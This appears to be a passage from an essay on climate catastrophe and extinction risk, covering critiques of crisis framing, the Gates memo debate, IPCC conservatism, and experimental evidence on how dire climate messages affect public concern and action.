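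In his 2020 essay "Against Crisis Epistemology", the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte objects to the belief that climate change is an unprecedented crisis that demands urgent action. Many Indigenous peoples have already lived through forced removal and the destruction of the environments they relied on, so for them the collapse of a society is not a new danger. Whyte argues that people who think a crisis is new and urgent feel entitled to act without others' consent. He wants responses to be based on relationships of trust, consent and mutual responsibility, even though these take time to build.

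A dispute in Norway shows what he fears. In 2021 the country's Supreme Court ruled that two wind farms on the Fosen peninsula violated the rights of Sámi reindeer herders. The turbines kept running, and the herders did not reach the last settlement agreement until 2024.

Cutting emissions to protect humanity as a whole also protects small societies, but a government that aims only to avoid global collapse might be satisfied with staying well below 4 °C, while the atolls are in danger above 2 °C. The objection is therefore correct, and no change to the probability of extinction would answer it. Whyte's argument also has a difficulty, because delay harms people who never consented to it. The herders had a right to refuse the turbines, but islanders in Kiribati need countries like Norway to replace fossil fuels quickly. According to figures the court quotes, the least developed countries produced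 0.4% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, and developed countries produced 57%. Rich countries therefore have a good reason to pay for a slower or more expensive project that has local consent, as long as they make up the lost emission cuts elsewhere.

### Does fear of catastrophe lead to bad policy?

In *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) agree that researchers should study the worst cases. But they dispute how neglected those cases are, and warn that exaggerated forecasts can support "despotism and rashness". Their main example is the fear of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s, which contributed to forced sterilisation and abortion in several countries. They cite an estimate that China's one-child policy led to as many as 100 million coerced abortions. They add that fascist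 movements have often used environmental fears to promote eugenics and oppose immigration.

During India's state of emergency of 1975–1977, the government carried out about 8 million sterilisations in a single year, many of them under pressure or by force. Voters removed the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, at the next election, partly because of this. This democratic check came too late for the people who had already been sterilised.

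Their other example is weaker. In 2021 Sri Lanka suddenly banned synthetic fertilisers, and harvests fell. Burgess and colleagues attribute the ban to concern about pollution. The news site changemakr.asia describes it as an attempt to promote organic farming, which the government abandoned after eight months. The country was also short of foreign currency to pay for imports. The episode is hardly evidence about fear of human extinction, though it is a good warning against imposing a drastic change on farmers before they have an alternative.

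Kemp and colleagues reply that democracies need accurate information about extreme risks and that false reassurance can also be dangerous. They point to research on nuclear winter, which they say strengthened disarmament campaigns rather than dictatorship. In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke doubts that more attention to catastrophe will compel political action. The nuclear case can't settle this, because the world's warhead stockpile began to fall in the late 1980s, a few years after the first studies of nuclear winter but also as the Cold War was ending.

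Kemp's own work with Cremer, *Democratising Risk*, shows that the nuclear threat could also weaken democracy. The threat helped justify much greater military secrecy in the United States and gave the president sole power to order a nuclear attack. Kemp and Cremer call governments' tendency to seize emergency powers in a crisis the "stomp reflex". They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where the executive had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the disaster's severity. This is only a correlation, and governments that handle disasters badly may also be more likely to have such powers. But it does cast doubt on the assumption that concentrating power saves lives.

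Some researchers who take catastrophe seriously seem willing to consider coercion. In *Reply to Ruhl and Craig*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) interpret two legal scholars as calling for experts to develop policies undemocratically, including forced relocation, and reject the idea. They recommend deliberative democracy, in which ordinary citizens, often chosen by lot, hear and discuss evidence, then make recommendations. France tried this in 2019–2020 with 150 citizens, who produced 149 climate proposals. The government weakened or dropped many of them, so an assembly can improve a decision but can't by itself restrain a government that wants to ignore it. Courts, elections and emergency laws that expire automatically are stronger protection.

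Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022), in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, worry more about hopelessness than about dictatorship. They agree that much climate science underestimates catastrophe, but fear that a research programme devoted to it could make climate change look unsolvable. They would put more effort into communities of roughly 10,000 to a million people, which are small enough for trust and large enough to achieve something. Their plan includes a public database of the strengths and weaknesses of about 100,000 communities, as well as simulation games and direct support.

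Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Bhowmik et al*, call the two programmes complementary. They argue that studying a risk does not imply that disaster is inevitable, because a risk is a probability that people can change. They also see no strong evidence that discussing extreme risks makes people fatalistic. The programmes seem to suit different problems. A town can build a cyclone shelter, but it can't stop several countries from banning grain exports at once. The programmes would still have to compete for the same research money, which neither letter discusses.

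### Who defines the danger?

When the first version of *Democratising Risk* appeared in 2021, Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, two of the best-known institutes in the field they were criticising. Their main target is what they call the "techno-utopian approach", which combines transhumanism, a strong form of longtermism and the view that more happy lives always make the world better.

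Few people hold all three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which under a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, a category that includes utilitarians, and a 2007 survey in which 90% of a transhumanist association's members were men. They concede that an unpopular view may be correct, but argue that a small group should not decide for everyone which dangers matter and which risks are worth taking to avoid them.

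Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis" is the idea that someone may invent a technology that destroys civilisation unless governments can prevent its misuse. He suggested that constant worldwide surveillance might then be necessary. Some readers would accept such surveillance in order to survive, but others would consider it a catastrophe in itself. Climate policy raises similar disagreements, such as whether a stable society that stops advancing technologically would be a disaster.

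Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study what could cause extinction separately from how bad it would be. Citizens could then debate the second question without being experts on the first. This would make the assumptions easier to see, but putting decisions to a vote would not protect everyone. Future generations can't vote, and the people of the atolls would be outvoted in any global ballot. A fair process would need both wider participation and rights that a majority can't override.

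### The Gates memo

In October 2025, shortly before the UN climate summit in Brazil, Bill Gates published *Three tough truths about climate*, a memo to attendees. He wrote that climate change would hurt the poor most but "will not lead to humanity's demise", and that a "doomsday" outlook was diverting money from better ways to help them. He wanted all climate spending judged by how much it improves lives per dollar.

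Gates's best evidence concerns health. He puts deaths from poverty-related health problems at about 8 million a year, compared with about 500,000 from extreme heat. Since 2000 the vaccine fund Gavi has spent $22 billion and prevented 19 million deaths, or about $1,160 per death prevented. But its budget for the next five years is 25% smaller. Gates also cites research in which projected deaths from climate change fall by more than half when the projections include poor countries' expected economic growth.

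At Gavi's average cost, $1 billion saves about 860,000 lives. A climate measure of the same price would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills 2 billion people by about 1 in 2,300 to save as many lives in expectation, counting only the worst cases. The next $1 billion for vaccines may save fewer lives than the average, because some children are harder to reach. If vaccines cost $5,000 per life saved, the climate measure would have to lower the chance by 1 in 10,000. Nobody has shown that any measure achieves a reduction this large for $1 billion, although cutting emissions also brings other benefits.

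Gates told reporters that he would accept an extra 0.1 °C of warming to eradicate malaria, according to SDG News' *Bill Gates to World Leaders* (2025). By Bressler's projections, each tenth of a degree between 2.4 °C and 4.1 °C adds about 4 million heat deaths by 2100 on average. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so it would cause as many deaths in about seven years. On those figures Gates is right, even if the other effects of warming raised the toll several times over, but the choice is hypothetical.

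Most climate money could not go to vaccines, because very little of it is aid to poorer countries. If Germany stopped subsidising heat pumps, Gavi would not automatically receive the savings. Gates's argument applies best to aid budgets, where a minister may have to choose between a solar farm and a vaccination programme.

Several scientists thought Gates had presented a false choice. The climate scientist Michael Mann said that Gates had things backwards because nothing threatens developing countries more than the climate crisis. Gates's figures suggest this is not true today, though Mann may be right about later decades if warming is severe. Kristie Ebi, a health researcher who also worked on *Climate Endgame*, agreed that climate talks should focus on human well-being but thought Gates had assumed too much about how fast clean technology would spread. A reply in Worth accepted that money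 is scarce but argued that the debate should go beyond how to divide existing funds. The geographer Mike Hulme was more sympathetic. In *‘Three Tough Truths About Climate’*, Hulme (2025) agreed that the risk is real but "not existential", and called the control of global temperature a poor policy target.

The economist Gernot Wagner called the memo a "Rorschach test" in *How to Measure Climate Progress* (2025), because anyone could quote it selectively. President Trump, for example, soon announced that Gates had admitted to being completely wrong about climate change. Gates had written that the problem "needs to be solved" and that every tenth of a degree matters. Gates also carelessly blamed an unnamed country's fertiliser ban on a wish to cut emissions. The country was evidently Sri Lanka, whose government had other reasons.

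At the summit, governments called for adaptation finance to triple by 2035, and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.4 billion over four years to help farmers adapt. But total development aid fell sharply in 2025, and donors' efforts to protect climate aid may have led to deeper cuts in health aid. That makes Gates's question about aid more pressing, but it doesn't show that fear of extinction caused the cuts.

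The weakest step in Gates's memo is treating a forecast that warming will *probably* be between 2 °C and 3 °C as enough to establish that civilisation will survive every possible outcome. But he doesn't need that claim, because vaccines are an excellent use of aid whether the chance of collapse is zero or 1 in 1,000, and emission cuts can be worthwhile even if there is no chance of extinction.

### The danger of too much caution

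David Spratt and Ian Dunlop, a former coal industry executive, make the opposite charge in *What Lies Beneath*, a 2018 Australian report. They argue that scientists avoid alarming conclusions, governments prefer comfortable ones, and the IPCC's need for consensus removes many of the alarming conclusions that remain. As a result, they say, policymakers plan for mid-range outcomes and neglect those that could destroy their societies.

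Scientists have raised similar concerns. Kemp and colleagues write that decisions by consensus tend to produce "lowest-common-denominator outcomes" in IPCC reports, though they value the panel's legitimacy. The climate researcher Kevin Anderson says in Inside Climate News' *Scientists Say It's 'Fatally Foolish' To Not Study Catastrophic Climate Outcomes* that people have been very reluctant to understand the full scale of the consequences.

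In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise 18–59 cm by the end of the century, but it left out any further acceleration in the flow of ice sheets because scientists couldn't yet model it well. In 2013 it included more of this effect, and the range rose to 26–82 cm. The IPCC had disclosed the omission in 2007, but an engineer who took 59 cm as the maximum would have built a sea wall too low.

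Researchers have also overstated climate risks, as when they used RCP8.5 as an ordinary forecast. Burgess and colleagues point out that even under pessimistic assumptions about growth, average incomes more than double in most countries by 2100. Higher incomes give some protection against hunger and disease, although averages don't show how the poorest people fare and the models leave out war. Scientists are therefore most likely to understate risks from processes they can't model, such as the break-up of ice or the failure of a state.

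Spratt and Dunlop's remedy can also distort a decision. In 2019 they published a scenario with 3 °C of warming by 2050, and newspapers reported it as a forecast that civilisation could end within thirty years. If an analyst takes five independent quantities and gives each a value with only a 10% chance of being exceeded, the chance that all five turn out at least that bad is 1 in 100,000. Such a scenario, like the actuaries' stress test, can test a plan but is not a forecast. An appraisal should give the likely result as well as the bad one, and name any process that the models omit.

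### A checklist for decisions

Before approving a measure on the grounds that it reduces the risk of extinction or collapse, a decision-maker can ask:

- Who gains, who pays, and who could lose land, income or rights?
- Did the people who stand to lose agree, and can they challenge the decision?
- Whose existence is in danger: humanity's, a country's or a people's?
- How many ordinary deaths and losses would the measure prevent or cause?
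- What would the money pay for otherwise, and could it really move there?
- If the measure needs emergency powers, when do they expire and who can end them sooner?
- Which important processes do the models leave out, and which assumptions are deliberately pessimistic?
- Would the choice be the same if the probability of extinction, or of any other permanent collapse, were zero?

Suppose a government wants to build a hydroelectric dam that would displace 20,000 people, and defends it as a response to an existential threat. Wind farms and batteries would cut emissions by the same amount, just as quickly, for $1 billion more. The government would have good reason to cut emissions even if there were no risk of extinction, but that risk, however high, is no reason to prefer the dam, because both options reduce it equally. The government is deciding whether to save $50,000 per person displaced,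 and the people who would have to move should have a say in that decision.

The harvest programme from the ministry's example also passes the last test, because it would save lives in a famine from which humanity recovers. A refuge where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation would probably fail it, since nearly all its value comes from preventing a permanent loss. The refuge may still be worth building, but the officials who propose it should publish the probability they used and the weight they gave to future lives, so that the people paying for it can dispute them.

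## Choosing how to speak of extinction and collapse in public

When officials publish the weight they give to extinction, most of their audience will disagree with it. Most people don't consider extinction far worse than a disaster with survivors, though more do when reminded of the long-term future.

### How bad people think extinction would be

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested a version of Parfit's comparison on 1,251 people in Britain and 855 in the United States. One group in each country considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most people ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those people then judged whether the difference in badness was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Anyone who chose the latter found extinction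 uniquely bad. Other randomly formed groups answered altered versions of the question.

| Version of the question | Found extinction uniquely bad, Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| With a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a long and wonderful future | 77% | 67% |

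Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and tend to overlook the long term. The zebra and sterility versions involve fewer human deaths, so the lost future stands out more (though the American result for sterility could be due to chance). A small separate sample of people who already devote themselves to existential risk answered very differently, with 24 of 28 finding extinction uniquely bad without any reminder. Specialists may therefore assume that the word "extinction" conveys much more than it does.

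A communicator could honestly use the reminder, which only points out that humanity could have a long future if it survives. The last version describes a world without war, crime or sadness, which nobody can guarantee. Even with the reminder, half of the British group and most of the American group did not find extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suspect that more people would find it uniquely bad if they thought harder, because people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to hold that view. That is weak evidence about who is right, since philosophers who have thought about extinction for decades still disagree.

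### Where extinction ranks among other problems

Newer surveys suggest that people call extinction a top priority mainly when they aren't asked to compare it with other issues. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63% of 185 Americans surveyed in 2022 agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". In a 2024 survey from the same paper, another 251 Americans ranked eight issues. Extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

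Extinction ranked low even though the median American in both surveys put the chance of it happening within 100 years at 5%, which is fifty times Ord's estimate of the existential risk from climate change. The median among 143 people in China was 15%. But the median American in the first survey said the chance would have to reach 30% before preventing extinction became the top priority, and the median Chinese respondent said 40%.

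Coleman and colleagues tried to change these priorities in two experiments. In one, with 1,000 Americans, half first considered how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be to become the top priority. This lowered the median chance of extinction they required from 20% to 9.5%, but they were no more willing than the other half to put extinction ahead of issues such as healthcare and education. In the other experiment, some of the 568 participants took a 10-to-15-minute lesson on expected value. The lesson didn't change their priorities either, but it lowered their median estimate of the chance of extinction to 5%, compared with 12% among those who had no lesson.

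The questions in these studies were about extinction from any cause, so we can learn little from them about particular climate policies. They still give campaigners reason to doubt that people who accept climate change as an extinction risk will therefore put it ahead of healthcare.

### Do dire messages backfire?

A well-known warning against frightening people about the climate rests on two small experiments. In *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011), the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer proposed that dire messages threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that some people protect that belief by doubting that warming is real.

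The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes the first experiment, in which 97 undergraduates read an article about warming that ended with either dire predictions or possible solutions. Those who believed strongly in a just world became more sceptical after the dire ending. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* describes the second experiment, in which 45 people unscrambled sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail" or sentences with the opposite meaning, then watched alarming videos about warming. Those who had unscrambled the sentences saying that justice prevails were more sceptical afterwards.

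The second experiment had only 22 or 23 people in each half, so a few unusual participants could have produced the result. Feinberg and Willer came to share this concern. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (2021), Willer, Abeles and colleagues called the original studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people, 48 times as many as in the two experiments combined.

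Other well-known findings about climate messages have also looked weaker in larger samples. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, ran five replications with 3,216 people and found limited evidence that three highly cited strategies are persuasive. They then tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six had a statistically significant effect, though even a small effect can be significant in a sample that large. The 2011 experiments therefore offer a plausible hypothesis about some audiences, but they can't support a general rule against dire messages.

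### A message that people share but don't act on

The largest test of a "doom and gloom" message found that its effect depends on what people are asked to do. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven climate interventions or a comparison passage from a literary text. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and willingness to share a climate tip on social media. Participants could also complete up to eight pages of a tedious number-checking task, and the researchers paid for a real tree for each page.

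The doom message, which described the consequences of climate change, increased willingness to share the tip by 12.1%, more than any other intervention. But it reduced the number of trees people earned.

Part of that reduction may have occurred because the interventions that reduced tree planting also took the longest, leaving participants with less time or patience for the task. Adjusting for time removed some, but not all, of the negative effects. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that planting a tree may also seem futile to someone who has just read about an overwhelming disaster. The experiment can't show which explanation matters more.

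The message also reduced support for climate policies among people with low to moderate belief in climate change (below about 65 on a scale of 0 to 100). Most participants were above this level, with an average of about 86, but this group includes the people campaigners most want to persuade. Writing a letter for a child to read in the future raised policy support more than any other intervention, but only by 2.6%.

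A charity that wants people to share a post could reasonably choose a frightening message, but these results give no reason to use one to recruit volunteers for slow, unpaid work. Neither result shows how hearing such messages for years affects people.

Single words seem to matter even less. Lauren Feldman and Sol Hart reported in 2021 that replacing "climate change" with "climate crisis" or "climate emergency" in news posts had little effect on Americans' engagement, though "emergency" made the news seem slightly less credible. In 2024 Danielle Goldwert and colleagues tested ten terms on about 6,000 people in 63 countries and found no effect on willingness to act. If "emergency" persuades hardly anyone, its political dangers are a stronger reason to avoid it. Neither study tested "extinction" or "collapse", which are more specific and might have different effects.

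### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

Critics such as Torres fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from people already harmed by warming. Psychologists have studied a similar idea, the "finite pool of worry", which holds that people worry less about one threat when another becomes more prominent. Some earlier research found that the 2008 recession displaced concern about climate change.

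The Covid-19 pandemic was a much harder test. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, they rated climate change as serious as before. The fourth, its rated seriousness for "you and your family", fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. In the second survey, 55% thought climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than Covid-19, and 33% thought the opposite.

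Attention to climate change did fall during the pandemic. The share of British tweets that mentioned "climate" dropped by more than half, from 0.145% in the year before to 0.064% in the first six months. *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry and finite pool of attention hypotheses* (Sisco et al., 2023) found the same pattern in the United States, Italy and China, where attention to climate change fell as worry about Covid-19 rose, but worry about climate change did not fall.

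The two British surveys don't settle whether other crises reduce climate worry, because school strikes and the Australian wildfires took place between them and may have offset some of the pandemic's effect. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a 2025 review of research on young people, reports mixed evidence, with some studies finding that climate worry falls during armed conflicts. But a limit on attention would be enough to support the critics' argument. If a newspaper has room for one climate story, a report on human extinction can displace one about a flood in Bangladesh, even if readers care about the flood as much as ever.

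The pandemic studies also compare climate change with a separate threat, whereas Torres's charge is about two ways of describing the same threat. The closest experiments are about artificial intelligence. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies in which a total of 10,800 people were shown news headlines. Headlines about existential risk raised concern about catastrophe but did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In one study, people who read these headlines rated the impact of present harms somewhat lower, but the next, larger study did not replicate this.

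The concern people express in surveys doesn't always carry over into votes or budgets. Voters in Washington State rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and a carbon fee in 2018, although surveys found that most people there were worried about global warming. Budgets can also change while public opinion stays the same, because a few officials or donors decide them. Surveys of the public therefore can't show whether the charge is true. Researchers would have to check whether funders who adopt the language of extinction then spend less on things like cyclone shelters than similar funders who don't.

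### Young people who think humanity is doomed

In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries about climate change. About 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed", 45% said their feelings about climate change harmed their daily lives, and 40% were hesitant to have children. Burgess and colleagues cite the last two figures when they suggest that "climate catastrophism" may be contributing to a mental health crisis among young people.

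Catastrophic messages may well distress people, but this survey can't show that they do. Respondents answered only once and were not compared with similar people who had heard fewer such messages. Direct experience of heat and storms could also cause distress. About three-quarters of respondents in India and the Philippines reported harm to their daily lives, compared with just over a quarter in Britain and the United States. Distress was also greater among those who thought governments were failing to respond. And anxious people may look for alarming news, so their distress may come before the messages.

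An experiment could give a catastrophic message to a random subset of young participants and measure all participants' distress several weeks later. It would show the effect of one message, but not of growing up with thousands. Researchers would also have to be careful not to harm the participants.

It is also unclear what people meant by "doomed". The median American surveyed by Coleman and colleagues put the chance of extinction within 100 years at only 5%. Those surveyed were mostly older people in one country, but the gap is so large that many of the 56% may have meant something vaguer, such as worsening hardship. A newspaper that reports 56% as the share of young people who expect human extinction is claiming more than the survey measured.

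Young people who can't sleep or study need help, whatever the cause. Telling them that collapse is certain would be wrong even if it upset nobody, and their distress is another reason not to do it.

### Pairing the danger with benefits for people alive now

Steel and colleagues think that climate debates too often present emission cuts as a sacrifice, whether by rich countries for poor ones, by the present generation for later ones, or by each person for everyone else. They propose saying instead that collapse is a serious risk for everyone, that cutting emissions substantially benefits people alive today, and that early action makes later action cheaper.

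Rapid, sustained cuts in emissions would noticeably slow warming within about two decades, so middle-aged people would benefit as well as children. By some estimates, two-thirds of the babies born when Steel and colleagues were writing may live to the end of the century. The air would become cleaner even sooner, and fossil-fuel particles cause an estimated 3.6 million to 8.7 million early deaths a year. Steel and colleagues also draw on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that much of the meaning in people's lives depends on believing that others will live on after them. If he is right, even someone who will die before any collapse has a stake in preventing it.

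They explain the third part with a game. Ten players can each put $1 into a pot, and the organiser multiplies the total by five and divides it equally among all ten. Each dollar returns only 50 cents to the player who paid it, so a selfish player contributes nothing, although everyone would gain $4 if all contributed. Now suppose that each contribution makes every later one 25 cents cheaper, as early purchases of solar panels did. The fifth player pays nothing, and those who follow are paid to join. If the first player's contribution leads the others to contribute in turn, the first player gains $4, so even a selfish player has a reason to start.

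The benefits to living people are the strongest part of the message, because cleaner air is worth having even if the risk of collapse is zero. The claim about collapse is less secure, since it relies partly on emissions scenarios that modellers now consider too high. The game fits solar power and batteries well, but Steel and colleagues acknowledge that low-carbon steel production is at a much earlier stage. A country that pays for the wrong technology could lose its money without persuading others to follow.

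Steel and colleagues hope that their framing will motivate people, but they didn't test whether it does. A good test would compare four groups of people, each reading about either the risk of collapse, the benefits, both or neither. If the benefits alone worked as well as both, the warning would add nothing. Some evidence supports presenting the benefits. In the trials reported in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (2025), the most effective strategies asked people to imagine future outcomes, particularly for themselves and those close to them.

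### What a communicator can justify saying

Experiments can help a communicator choose between true statements, but they can't justify using a false one because it persuades. *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* (Nordgren, 2021) distinguishes pessimism about unchecked warming from pessimism about people's ability to limit it. Someone can believe that 4 °C of warming would be disastrous but that the world can avoid it. Jem Bendell, a British academic who writes about sustainability, is pessimistic about both and predicts "inevitable near-term social collapse", but the evidence on warming and collapse doesn't show that collapse is inevitable.

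More than 11,000 scientists signed a 2019 statement that scientists should warn of catastrophic threats and "tell it like it is". Nordgren objects that models of the climate and society are too uncertain for science to do this in any simple way. But a speaker can be frank about the uncertainty too. This sentence is accurate:

> "If governments do no more than keep their 2025 policies, there is about a one-in-four chance of 4 °C of warming by 2150. Nobody knows how likely that much warming is to make societies collapse, but cutting emissions reduces the danger and gives us cleaner air now."

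The one-in-four figure comes from Hausfather's runs of the Medium scenario, and a speaker should be ready to name the source and update the number. The sentence gives a probability for the warming but not for the collapse. It also mentions a benefit to listeners that doesn't depend on the worst case happening.

This one is overstated:

> "Scientists agree that climate change will destroy civilisation within our children's lifetimes unless we act now."

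Scientists don't agree that climate change "will destroy civilisation unless we act now", and "will" turns a possibility into a forecast. "Destroy civilisation" could mean anything from the collapse of several states to the permanent end of industrial society. "Unless we act now" suggests a single deadline after which cutting emissions is pointless, although less warming would still do less harm.

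A speaker from the Maldives could justifiably use stronger language, calling warming above 2 °C a threat to their country's existence without making any claim about the survival of humanity.
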